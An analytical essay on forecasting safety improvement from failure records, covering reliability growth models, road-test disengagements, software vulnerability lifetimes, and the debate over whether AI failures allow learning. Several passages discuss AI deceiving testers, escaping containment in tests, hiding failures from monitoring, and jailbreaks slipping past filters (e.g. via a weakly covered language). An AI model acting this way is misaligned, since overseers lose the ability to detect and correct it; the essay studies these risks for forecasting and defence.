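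A record that starts late can make progress look too fast. Suppose a technology's failure rate stays level for 36 years. Then a law creates inspectors who collect statistics and enforce repairs, and the rate falls tenfold in ten years. The statistics cover only those ten years, but the improvement took 46 years from the technology's arrival. For AI, systematic records have barely begun. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, draws on news reports and so contains the incidents that journalists found interesting.

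The bias can also go in the other direction. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) found that first versions of major technologies were usually terrible and then improved fast. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser appeared in 1960, then every six months for more than fifteen years. If safety improves in the same way, a record that starts late misses the fastest gains and makes the time to a tenfold fall look too long. But these examples measure speed and brightness rather than safety, and Korzekwa says that his sample favours technologies with clear measures of progress. He puts the chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 percent.

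Leaving out abandoned technologies causes a different error. In Cruise's Californian road tests, disengagements per mile were falling at a pace that would have cut them tenfold in about 2.6 years. Cruise later lost its licence, and its owners decided to close it in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these cases as evidence that the market punishes unsafe companies, and they may well be right. But anyone who measured progress only at the companies still operating would overestimate how reliably developers make such cars safe. The error is larger when a whole technology is abandoned. Operators gave up hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, so modern tables of transport safety don't include a slow decline in airship accidents.

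The remedy is to list the technologies before looking at how they turned out, and to keep the failures on the list. A forecaster should also record when each technology came into use, when its statistics begin and who collected them. These steps help show whether a rate taken from past technologies is likely to be too high or too low, though they don't recover the missing data.

### Whether engineers can learn from AI's failures

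Using any class in the table as a comparison means assuming that people survive failures and learn from them. The main dispute about using history at all is whether this will remain true of AI.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor assume that established patterns will hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Steamboat owners, mining companies and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the consequences of accidents. Regulation ended these races by making the companies pay for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in each industry that adopts AI. They also say that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone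 gave it control of a factory.

They apply this reasoning even to an AI system that behaves well during tests but plans to misbehave later, calling such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception, and defences outside the model can limit the damage if both methods fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this reasoning fails for AI systems much more capable than people. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of their argument appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*: engineers usually discover simple, robust solutions only after years of using fragile ones. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid function, which transmits training signals badly through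 many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. Yudkowsky expects the builders of superhuman AI to have only the equivalent of sigmoids on their "first critical try", the first attempt where failure would leave nobody able to try again.

The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It* also questions how much AI can help with defence. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that weak AI systems could repair many superficial flaws in the world's computer security, but that a system able to repair the deep ones would almost certainly be dangerous itself. A clever enough system might also subvert the analysis people were using to check it.

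*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes several critics who reply that most attempts are not critical. Joe Carlsmith writes that people still get to learn from failures that don't end humanity, and Sam Marks thinks Yudkowsky's phrase plays down the value of this trial and error. Another reply is that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch it and improve their methods.

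*The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* raises a different objection. If having to succeed at the first attempt added 10 percent to the cost of a rocket but 1,000 percent to the cost of a safe AI system, the lack of a second chance would explain little of that difference by itself. The pessimist must be claiming that making AI safe, and learning from harmless experiments with it, is far harder than other engineering. That could be true, but it needs separate evidence.

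Much then depends on whether weak and strong AI systems fail for the same reasons. If they do, engineers can apply what they learn from today's failures to later systems, and the rate of safety improvement seen in a past technology may apply too. If strong systems fail in new ways, engineers will have to start learning again when mistakes do the most harm. The agents that escaped their containment during cybersecurity tests support the critics to some extent, because people noticed the escapes and could study them. They are weaker evidence about a system capable enough to hide what it was doing.

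Each argument covers different failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to accidents in ordinary products and to misuse that does limited, visible damage, such as fraud. Companies and regulators see many of these failures and can respond, so past rates of improvement are a reasonable guide. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI. They also acknowledge that AI might be adopted faster than regulators can respond, or that one company might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before its bad safety record put it out of business.

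Yudkowsky's argument applies to loss of control over a system more capable than the people supervising it. A rate taken from past technologies doesn't help with that kind of failure, because the rate describes a series of failures and loss of control might happen only once. His argument is no reason to doubt the rate for lesser failures, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong fare.

Help with a biological weapon falls between the two. Humanity would probably survive one successful attack and learn from it, but nobody would accept a series of attacks as a way to improve a filter. Developers have to learn from red teams instead, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on controls on buying dangerous materials. Accident rates for boilers or aircraft are a poor guide to this case because those industries improved by investigating real disasters.

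AI systems that hide their failures could distort the failure record long before any failure became irreversible. If monitoring catches half of an agent's serious failures at first, but only one in twenty once later versions hide them, the recorded rate falls tenfold even though the agent fails just as often. Developers can guard against this by planting known failures and measuring how many the monitoring finds, although planted failures may be easier to spot than ones an AI system is trying to hide.

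## Turning a record of failures into a rate of improvement

Reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and repair its defects, usually slows down. The defects that cause the most failures tend to show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. The formula for the time to a tenfold fall ignores this slowdown and assumes that the failure rate declines steadily. Statisticians have several models of the slowdown, but two of them can fit the same two years of data exactly and still give forecasts for the tenth year that differ more than thirtyfold.

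In these models, t is the exposure so far, in whatever unit suits the system. It can stand for calendar time only if the system is used at a constant rate.

### The power law of Duane and Crow

In the pattern that the engineer James Duane observed, the failure rate falls by the same percentage each time total exposure doubles. His formula is a power law:

n(t) / t = k t^(−α)

Here n(t) is the number of failures so far, k sets the level, and α sets the speed of improvement. If α is zero, the system isn't improving. A NASA paper, *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, gives 0.2 to 0.6 as the usual range for α. The figures Littlewood and Strigini reported for a military command system imply an α of about 0.5.

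Suppose an AI agent causes 100 serious failures in its first million tasks and 400 in its first ten million. Failures per million tasks have fallen from 100 to 40 while exposure has grown tenfold, so

α = ln(100/40) / ln(10) ≈ 0.4

The figure of 40 per million is an average over the agent's whole history, including the early period when it failed more often. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* explains that multiplying this average by 1 − α gives the current rate, which here is about 24 per million. A developer that divides all failures to date by all tasks to date therefore overstates its agent's current failure rate. Both rates fall by the same proportion over any period, so either gives the same time to a tenfold fall.

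Exposure has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α) for the rate to fall tenfold. The number of years this takes depends on how much people use the system each year. The row for 0.283 comes from a line fitted in the NASA paper to 56 failures, a dataset that the statistician Larry Crow used as an example.

| α | Growth in total exposure needed for a tenfold fall | Years if total exposure doubles every year | Years if it grows tenfold every year | Growth in the total number of failures by then |
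|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 16.6 | 5.0 | 10,000-fold |
| 0.283 | 3,400-fold | 11.7 | 3.5 | 340-fold |
| 0.4 | 316-fold | 8.3 | 2.5 | 32-fold |
| 0.6 | 46-fold | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5-fold |

When use grows rapidly, the failure rate falls tenfold sooner, but no fewer failures happen along the way. At an α of 0.4, the total number of failures grows 32-fold by the time the rate has fallen tenfold, whether that takes two and a half years or eight.

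The improvement also slows when growth in use slows. If a service's total exposure has been doubling every year, last year's use makes up half of the total. At an α of 0.4, the next tenfold fall in its failure rate takes about 8 years if the doubling continues, but about 630 years if yearly use stays at last year's level. The yearly rate of safety improvement measured during a boom in an AI product's use can therefore be expected to last only as long as the boom does.

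Duane's formula only fits a line to the data. Crow turned it into a statistical model by assuming that the number of failures in any interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, with an average that changes as exposure builds up. According to the Reliability Analysis Center's *Reliability Growth*, this lets engineers calculate a margin of error for present and future failure rates. They can then check whether the range for α includes zero, in which case the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

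The main weakness of the power law is that it never levels off. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* warns that reliability growth usually stops. Another NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, describes the typical pattern as an exponential decline in the failure rate followed by a longer period at a constant rate. The average failure rate since the start keeps falling during that second period, because the early failures are spread over more use.

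This can badly mislead a forecaster. A machine might have 50 early failures, all from defects that engineers repair within its first 1,000 hours, plus one failure every 100 hours from causes that nobody manages to remove. After 1,000 hours it has had 60 failures, or 0.06 per hour. After 10,000 hours it has had 150, or 0.015 per hour. Those two averages give an α of 0.6, at the top of the usual range, yet the machine has failed at a constant 0.01 per hour since hour 1,000. Extending the power law to 100,000 hours would predict a failure rate nearly seven times too low. A forecaster can avoid this error by counting the failures in each period separately and looking for the point where the rate stops falling.

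### A finite stock of defects

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published a model in 1979 that starts from a different picture. A program contains a fixed number of defects, and engineers remove each one when it causes a failure. The expected number of failures by exposure t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number of defects at the start and b is the rate at which each remaining defect causes a failure. The program's failure rate is b times the number of defects left, or ab e^(−bt). It falls by the same percentage with every unit of exposure, so a tenfold fall takes ln(10)/b, or about 2.3/b.

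For a program in constant use, two yearly counts are enough to estimate both numbers. If it fails 39 times in its first year and 24 times in its second, then

b = ln(39/24) ≈ 0.49 per year

a = 39 / (1 − 24/39) ≈ 101

A tenfold fall takes about 4.7 years, and about 38 of the 101 defects remain after the second year. If use had doubled every year instead, it would have taken about two and a half years to build up as much exposure as 4.7 years at the first year's level.

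These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the counts. Chance could easily have moved four failures from the first year to the second, making the counts 35 and 28. The estimate of b would then be 0.22, the estimated number of defects at the start would be 175, and a tenfold fall would take 10.3 years.

The model also makes some generous assumptions. It gives every defect the same chance of causing a failure. It also assumes that repairs never introduce new defects, as Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) point out in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*. Many software records count defects that testers find rather than failures that users experience. If a repair takes months to reach users, they keep running into a defect that the record already counts as fixed.

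### Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case

A forecaster can calculate the highest failure rate a system could still have, instead of extrapolating from its past failures. Bishop and Bloomfield do this in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* by assuming that people use the system in the same way throughout, that engineers repair each defect the first time it causes a failure, and that repairing one defect doesn't change how often the others cause failures.

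If a defect causes λ failures per hour until someone repairs it, the chance that it survives t hours without causing a failure is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore λe^(−λt), the rate multiplied by the chance that the defect is still there. The table shows this contribution for three defects after 1,000 hours.

| How often the defect causes a failure | Chance that it is still there after 1,000 hours | Expected contribution, in failures per million hours |
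|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |

Engineers have almost certainly removed the frequent defect by then, and the rare one does little harm. The worst is the one in between. Setting the derivative of λe^(−λt) to zero shows that the contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. No defect can contribute more than that, whatever its λ. A system that started with N defects therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

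N / (et)

An agent that started with 100 defects would cause at most 37 failures per million tasks after its first million tasks, and at most 3.7 per million after ten million. The limit falls tenfold whenever total exposure grows tenfold, which takes 3.3 years if exposure doubles every year. The actual failure rate may be lower, and Bishop and Bloomfield note that the limit doesn't show when, or whether, engineers will find the remaining defects.

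The true rate reaches the limit only if every defect has λ = 1/t. If the defects' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about 4.2 times too high. Bishop and Bloomfield expect it to be less than ten times too high for most realistic software. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

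The limit depends on assumptions that can fail. If people start using a system in a new way, its failure rate can jump, because past use provides no evidence about the newly exercised parts of the program. A bad repair that creates a new defect matters less in the long run. The new defect can add at most 1/(et′) to the failure rate, where t′ is the exposure since the repair, so in time it is no worse than the defect it replaced. Poor diagnosis has a lasting effect, because the limit becomes d times as high if engineers need d failures to track down each defect.

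Bishop and Bloomfield tested the theory on an experiment in which researchers ran three versions of the same program side by side and repaired defects whenever the results differed. The three versions had 31 distinct defects between them. Most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum, as the theory predicts. But Bishop and Bloomfield knew the number of defects, N, because the experiment was over. Normally someone has to estimate N beforehand, for example from the length of the program.

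That estimate is much harder to make for AI safeguards. A language model has no list of instructions in which to count mistakes, and each new wording that gets past its training might count as a separate defect. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of an infinite number of infinitely small defects, in which testing and repair leave the failure rate unchanged. Fixing jailbreaks one wording at a time could come close to this case, and then only a change that blocks many wordings at once would help. Undetected attacks also raise the limit, for the same reason that poor diagnosis does. If a developer notices only one successful attack in ten, the limit is ten times as high.

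### Why the forecasts separate

For the program with 39 failures in its first year and 24 in its second, the predicted failure rate depends heavily on the model. The power law and Goel and Okumoto's model both fit these counts exactly. The table gives the rate each predicts, along with Bishop and Bloomfield's limit for a program that started with 101 defects.

| Years of constant use | Power law (α = 0.31), failures per year | Goel and Okumoto (a = 101, b = 0.49), failures per year | Bishop and Bloomfield's limit for 101 defects, failures per year |
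|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.003 | 1.9 |

The power law predicts more failures than the worst case allows because it sets no limit on the number of defects. It predicts 192 failures in the first ten years, but 101 defects could cause at most 101 failures if engineers repaired each one after its first failure. The models differ in how many rare defects they imply are still undiscovered, and two years of data contain almost no information about that number.

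The best-known evidence on rare defects comes from IBM. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), E. N. Adams modeled each defect as causing problems at its own rate. Most defects caused failures very rarely. A relatively small number caused most of the problems, and people found those early in a program's service life.

A mixture like this can produce rapid improvement that abruptly slows. Suppose a program has 10 defects that each cause a failure once a year and 1,000 that each cause one every thousand years. It starts at 11 failures a year. After five years, nearly all the frequent defects are gone and the rate has fallen tenfold, to about 1.1. The next tenfold fall takes more than 2,200 years. A forecaster who fitted Goel and Okumoto's model to the first five years would conclude that the program had hardly any defects left. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit would be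 about 70 times the actual rate after five years but almost equal to it after a thousand.

Adams concluded that, once a program had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical user would do better to repair most of its remaining defects only after they caused trouble. Repairs can introduce new defects, so fixing a very rare one may do more harm than good. That advice is unsafe for software under attack, because an attacker who learns of a defect that ordinary users would meet once in a thousand years can exploit it immediately. This is one reason to study vulnerability lifetimes separately.

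A sensible forecaster will therefore fit more than one model and check how far ahead the predictions stay close. In the example, the power law and Goel and Okumoto's model are within about 20 percent of each other at the end of the second year but differ almost fourfold by the end of the fifth. Once the models diverge, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's beliefs about rare defects.

### Fitting the Californian road tests

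Real records add the problem of random scatter. For the Californian road tests, with 479 disengagements over two years, Pan and colleagues fitted this trend for each company:

expected disengagements in month k = miles driven in month k × e^(c + βk)

The number c sets the starting rate per mile, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of that rate. The model assumes a steady percentage change per month, so a tenfold fall takes 2.303/(−β) months. The last two columns of the table follow from the slopes and standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.

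| Company | Disengagements | β, with standard error | Variance of the monthly counts, relative to the Poisson prediction | Months to a tenfold fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −0.021 (0.016) | 2.03 | 110 | 44 to never |
| Cruise | 154 | −0.072 (0.012) | 1.09 | 32 | 24 to 48 |
| Pony AI | 43 | −0.146 (0.042) | 2.99 | 16 | 10 to 36 |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.008 (0.023) | 1.12 | No fall | 62 to never |

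The fourth column shows why Pan and colleagues couldn't tell Waymo's decline from no change. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the average. Waymo had about nine disengagements in a typical month, so its monthly counts should have differed from the trend by about three, the square root of nine, but they differed by more than four. Pan and colleagues corrected for this extra variation by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number in that column, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016.

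The correction moved Waymo's slope from about 1.9 standard errors below zero, roughly the conventional threshold for statistical significance, to only 1.3. Cruise and Pony AI were improving too fast for the correction to matter. Pan and colleagues suggest that Waymo's disengagements may have clustered in certain months, or that the company may have changed its cars or routes. The correction allows for such causes but can't show which of them, if any, occurred.

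An earlier analysis of the same data, by Min and colleagues, was more favourable to Waymo. According to Zheng and colleagues, it used the exact date of each disengagement and the mileage of each car, and tried several shapes of curve instead of one. The estimated rates declined for both Waymo and Cruise, which suggested that both were improving. This method uses more of the available information, since monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. But a downward slope alone doesn't rule out chance, and the wide scatter in Waymo's monthly counts is a reason for caution. For a base rate, it seems best to record Waymo as uncertain, with a tenfold fall in its disengagement rate taking anywhere from under four years to forever.

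More data would narrow that range. When disengagements arrive at a roughly constant pace, the standard error of the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 1.5. If Waymo's rate was falling by 2.1 percent a month, about 40 months of similar reports would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline, but the record covered only 24 months. Developers replace most AI models well before 40 months.

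### Mistakes that look like progress

Several common mistakes make a safeguard seem to improve when it hasn't. Each of them leaves signs in the data.

The most basic mistake is to fit a curve to the number of failures without knowing how much the system was used. If a chatbot loses half its users every year, it might have 40 failures in one year, 20 in the next and 10 in the third. Goel and Okumoto's model fits those counts perfectly and implies that engineers have removed 70 of 80 defects, even if they have fixed nothing. Failures that rise and fall in step with use are a warning sign. It is impossible to check for this where nobody recorded use, as with the 878 incidents in the AI Incident Database when Zheng and colleagues described it.

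Changes in testing effort cause similar trouble when the record measures exposure in days. A company that doubles its testing team in March will find more defects that month, and will stop finding them if it moves the team to another product in June. The curve then has bumps and plateaus that match staffing decisions. If testers start slowly while they learn the product, the curve takes an S shape that Goel and Okumoto's model can't reproduce. Counting tester-hours or test runs instead of days removes most of these distortions.

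What the testers try matters as much as how long they spend. Suppose a filter misses 0.1 percent of dangerous requests in English and 5 percent of those in Welsh. If a tenth of the test requests are in Welsh, the overall failure rate is 0.59 percent. If the testers later cut the Welsh share to a hundredth, the rate drops to 0.15 percent, and the filter seems four times better although nobody has changed it. Separate results for each language would show that neither failure rate had changed. An attacker who knows about the weakness will write only in Welsh and succeed 5 percent of the time. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo) shows how to adjust the limit on a failure rate when the mix of requests in real use differs from the mix in the test.

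Red teams often learn new methods of attack, which can make the measured failure rate jump even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Repeating an old set of attacks alongside the new ones separates the effect of new methods from changes in the safeguard, provided the developer hasn't trained the safeguard on the old set.

People also often treat a changed system as if it were the same one. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide to Crow's model, warns against using the model across more than one phase of testing. A changed system shows up in the data as a step at each release date. If three versions of a filter, each in use for six months, let through 8, 4 and 2 dangerous requests per thousand, a single curve through all three gives a tenfold fall every 1.7 years. But if the rate stayed level while each version was in use, all the improvement came from replacing the filter rather than from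 repairing defects in service, and a forecast depends on whether the next replacement will halve the rate again.

A release can also introduce new defects, so the failure rate jumps with each version and then falls as engineers fix them. A single curve fitted across all versions may show no improvement even when engineers are repairing defects quickly. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the version with every failure and treating each change of model as a repair, so that engineers can compare the failure rates before and after the change.

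### How accurate the forecasts have been

A model that fits past failures well may still predict later ones badly. The fair test is to fit the model to only the early part of a record and compare its forecast with the rest. For each of 60 records of software defects, Kim and colleagues fitted six classical models to the first half and used the best-fitting one to forecast the second half. The median error over the 60 records was 15.5 percent of the cumulative number of defects.

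Goel and Okumoto's model did not fit the first half best in any of the 60 cases, and for many records the fitting procedure couldn't find a solution for it. The Gompertz curve, a general S-shaped growth curve that wasn't designed for software, fit best most often, in 19 cases. Kim and colleagues caution that the best fit to the first half doesn't guarantee the best forecast of the second.

A neural network trained on artificial records generated from classical models brought the typical error down to 11.9 percent. It beat the best-fitting classical model on 38 records and lost on 21. Training the same kind of network on real records from other projects gave an error of 12.6 percent. Mixing real and artificial records gave 14.2 percent, higher than with either kind alone.

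The 15 percent error is in the cumulative total, which includes many defects that testers had already found before the forecast began. The error in the number of new defects, which matters more for estimating a future failure rate, can be much larger. If testers find 100 defects in the first half of a project and 30 in the second, a forecast of 150 in total is only 15 percent too high, but it predicts 50 new defects instead of 30, which is 67 percent too high. Kim and colleagues also looked ahead only by the length of the existing record, whereas a tenfold fall in the failure rate at an α of 0.4 requires total exposure to grow 316-fold. Bishop and Bloomfield developed their worst-case method because they found that the usual models tended to work over short periods but not over much longer ones.

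Most of those records come from conventional software, and the evidence on AI is thinner. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and retrained it on them. The researchers fitted growth models to the first 90 percent of the failure record and predicted the last 10 percent. The classifier's accuracy fell under attack and then recovered with retraining. But the researchers used only two standard methods of altering pictures, so the recovery is weak evidence about how a classifier would fare against attackers who invent new methods.

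Researchers also tested the assumption that failures are independent by injecting errors into the parts of a simulated self-driving car that detect and locate objects. Models that treated each part separately predicted errors less accurately than a model in which an error in one part could trigger errors in another. AI agents probably fail similarly, since one wrong step can make every later step wrong. If so, a developer who fits a simple Poisson model to an agent's failures will get too narrow a margin of error, as Waymo did before the correction.

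## How fast repair removes flaws from existing software

Programmers usually add to a large program and leave most of the old code alone, so its security depends on how quickly people find and repair the vulnerabilities already there. Researchers measure this by vulnerability lifetime, the time between a vulnerability entering the code and its repair. In large open-source programs, average lifetimes run from about two to nine years. At those rates, the number of remaining vulnerabilities would fall tenfold in roughly 5 to 20 years if nobody added new ones, but some records show no fall.

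### OpenBSD over 22 years

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), asked whether software becomes more secure with age. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long given priority to security. If OpenBSD wasn't running out of old vulnerabilities, systems whose developers cared less about security were unlikely to be. OpenBSD also keeps a public history of every change to its code, which let them trace each reported vulnerability by hand to the release that introduced it.

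"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" followed 15 releases of OpenBSD over 7.5 years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62 percent) were already present in version 2.3. That is roughly in proportion to the amount of old code, since at least 61 percent of the lines in the last release had stayed the same since version 2.3.

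Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The midpoints of the two halves are 3.75 years apart, so at a steady rate of decline, reports would take about 12 years to fall to a tenth of their starting level. Because the counts are small, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 7 to 31 years.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the decline. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only one, Musa's logarithmic model, was acceptable. Under that model, the estimated reporting rate fell from 0.051 per day to 0.024. If the rate fell by the same percentage each year, a tenfold fall would take 23 years. But in Musa's model the expected wait between reports grows by the same number of days each year, about three here, so a tenfold fall takes about 60 years.

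Half of the 87 old vulnerabilities went undiscovered for more than 2.6 years. The true median is higher, because some vulnerabilities were still undiscovered when the study ended. The study also measured time only from version 2.3, although much of the code was older.

Nobody recorded how many people were looking for vulnerabilities or how skilled they were, so part of the decline could reflect a loss of interest. The count could also understate the progress, because OpenBSD's developers added protections, such as randomised memory allocation, that made the remaining vulnerabilities less harmful without removing them.

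*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Of its 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 114 were found after the earlier study. The rate of discovery fell from about 20 a year up to late 2005 to about 8 a year afterwards. At this pace a tenfold fall takes about 27 years, though the counts include vulnerabilities in newly written code.

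The number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that both programs became more secure, but acknowledge that their figures for recent releases may be too low, because people have had less time to search them. Suppose vulnerabilities take four years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each year. By 2020, people would have found 92 percent of those in a 2010 release but only 39 percent of those in a 2018 release. The newer release would look less than half as vulnerable even if the two were equally bad. This bias can't explain much of the fall in OpenBSD's first decade, since people had at least ten more years to search those releases.

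### From a lifetime to a rate

Lifetimes are hard to measure because developers seldom record when a vulnerability entered the code. Shi and colleagues dated each vulnerability to the most recent edit, before the repair, of any line the repair changed. For example, one OpenBSD repair deleted a 64-line function. Sixty-three of the lines came from a 2017 revision and one from a much earlier version, so they dated the vulnerability to 2017. This method gives median lifetimes of 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 days for Firefox, which are closer to minimums than to best estimates. When they used the earliest date instead, 306 Firefox vulnerabilities that had seemed less than a year old appeared older than that.

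Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated when each vulnerability was introduced by taking a weighted average of the possible dates. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers or researchers had already traced. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long. For Firefox, their median lifetime was 1,082 days, three and a half times Shi and colleagues' figure. Forecasters comparing lifetimes from different studies therefore need to check how each study dated the vulnerabilities.

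Across 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, the average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, except for the oldest 2 percent or so. In such a distribution, every remaining vulnerability has the same chance of repair each year, however old it is. The share still in the code t years after its introduction is

S(t) = e^(−t/m)

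where m is the average lifetime. Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. Setting it to one tenth gives a time to a tenfold fall of m × ln 10, or about 2.3m. An average of 4 years therefore means a half-life of 2.8 years and a tenfold fall in 9.2 years. An average of 2.5 years means a half-life of 1.7 years and a tenfold fall in 5.8.

The projects differ widely. Chromium is the code behind Google's Chrome browser, OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic, and Tcpdump records the data passing over a network.

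| Project | Average lifetime (years) | Half-life (years) | Time to a tenfold fall (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 4.1 | 2.8 | 9.5 |

The last column applies only to vulnerabilities that people eventually find, because a vulnerability enters the calculation only when somebody repairs it. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and current methods can find 200 of them. If those 200 last four years on average, the calculation will give a tenfold fall in 9.2 years. But after 9.2 years the program will still have 820 vulnerabilities, 20 of the findable ones and all 800 of the others, so the total will have fallen by only 18 percent. The 800 do no harm until an attacker has a better method of finding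 them.

The column also assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities. If programmers add 50 a year and each lasts four years on average, the program will settle at about 200 vulnerabilities. Each year's batch still shrinks tenfold in 9.2 years, but new vulnerabilities replace the ones that are repaired. To lower the total, people would have to find vulnerabilities faster or introduce fewer, for example by moving to memory-safe programming languages, as Android did.

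Several of the 11 projects appear to be in this position. The average age of vulnerabilities at repair rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that programmers are adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they repair them, while the code as a whole gets older. The average could also rise if developers now introduce fewer vulnerabilities and are working through a backlog of old ones, but then young vulnerabilities should make up a shrinking share of repairs, changing the shape of the age distribution. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the distribution stayed exponential and only stretched.

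The age of the code also complicates comparisons between projects. A ten-year-old program can't contain a twenty-year-old vulnerability, so a short average vulnerability lifetime may mean only that a project is young. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest comparing the age of the vulnerabilities with the age of all the code instead. In the four projects they compared this way, the vulnerabilities were younger than the code, and in Chromium the gap was widening. They read this as a hint that the oldest code may be maturing, with few vulnerabilities left to find. Few people may be searching the oldest code, but Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that searchers treat old and very old code very differently.

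### Records that show no decline

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, questioned the value of this work. If a program has so many vulnerabilities that repairing one hardly affects how many others people find, publishing that vulnerability may do more harm than good. Attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the repair. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a vulnerability that Microsoft had disclosed and repaired two months earlier. Many machines still lacked the update, and one estimate put the cost of the attack at $8 billion.

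According to Ozment and Schechter, Rescorla found no convincing decline in vulnerability reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did decline for Red Hat 6.2, but he noted other possible explanations. The exponential curves he fitted had half-lives from 10 months to 3.5 years, which would mean that reports fall tenfold in about 3 to 12 years. These figures deserve little weight because he couldn't rule out a constant reporting rate for three of the four systems. Ozment and Schechter also object that his database didn't reliably record when each vulnerability entered the code.

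Later evidence from Debian, a large collection of free software built around Linux, supports Rescorla. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities in Debian's packages from 2001 to 2016. The yearly number rose both in total and per affected package, so the increase was not simply due to Debian having more packages.

They then tested whether updates were to blame, using PHP, a programming language used on most websites. Before version 7 arrived in Debian's testing area, people reported about four vulnerabilities a quarter in version 5, and afterwards they reported about ten. Of the 93 vulnerabilities that affected version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017, 78 were also in version 5. The new release seems to have attracted people who found mostly old vulnerabilities. The pattern was similar for OpenJDK, an implementation of the Java platform, where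 36 of 38 vulnerabilities in version 8 also affected version 7.

Finally, they followed a single stable release, Debian 7, from May 2013 to November 2017. Vulnerability reports rose, even though its maintainers mostly limit changes to repairs, which should make its vulnerabilities run out. The counts for about a year of that period may include some vulnerabilities found only in Debian 8, but the rise continued after that. A later article, *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020), again found no clear evidence that the rate of new vulnerabilities in widely used software decreases over time.

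Repair can remove many of a program's vulnerabilities even when the rate of reports stays constant. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 vulnerabilities and people report and repair 100 a year. After five years half of them are gone, so searchers must have become about twice as effective to keep finding 100 a year, whether through numbers, skill or better tools. The jump in reports for PHP 5 shows how strongly attention can affect the count. *Software Security Economics* (2012) gives further evidence of this. It found no support for a decline in repairs at Mozilla or the Apache and Tomcat web servers, but at Mozilla and Tomcat the number of people making repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs.

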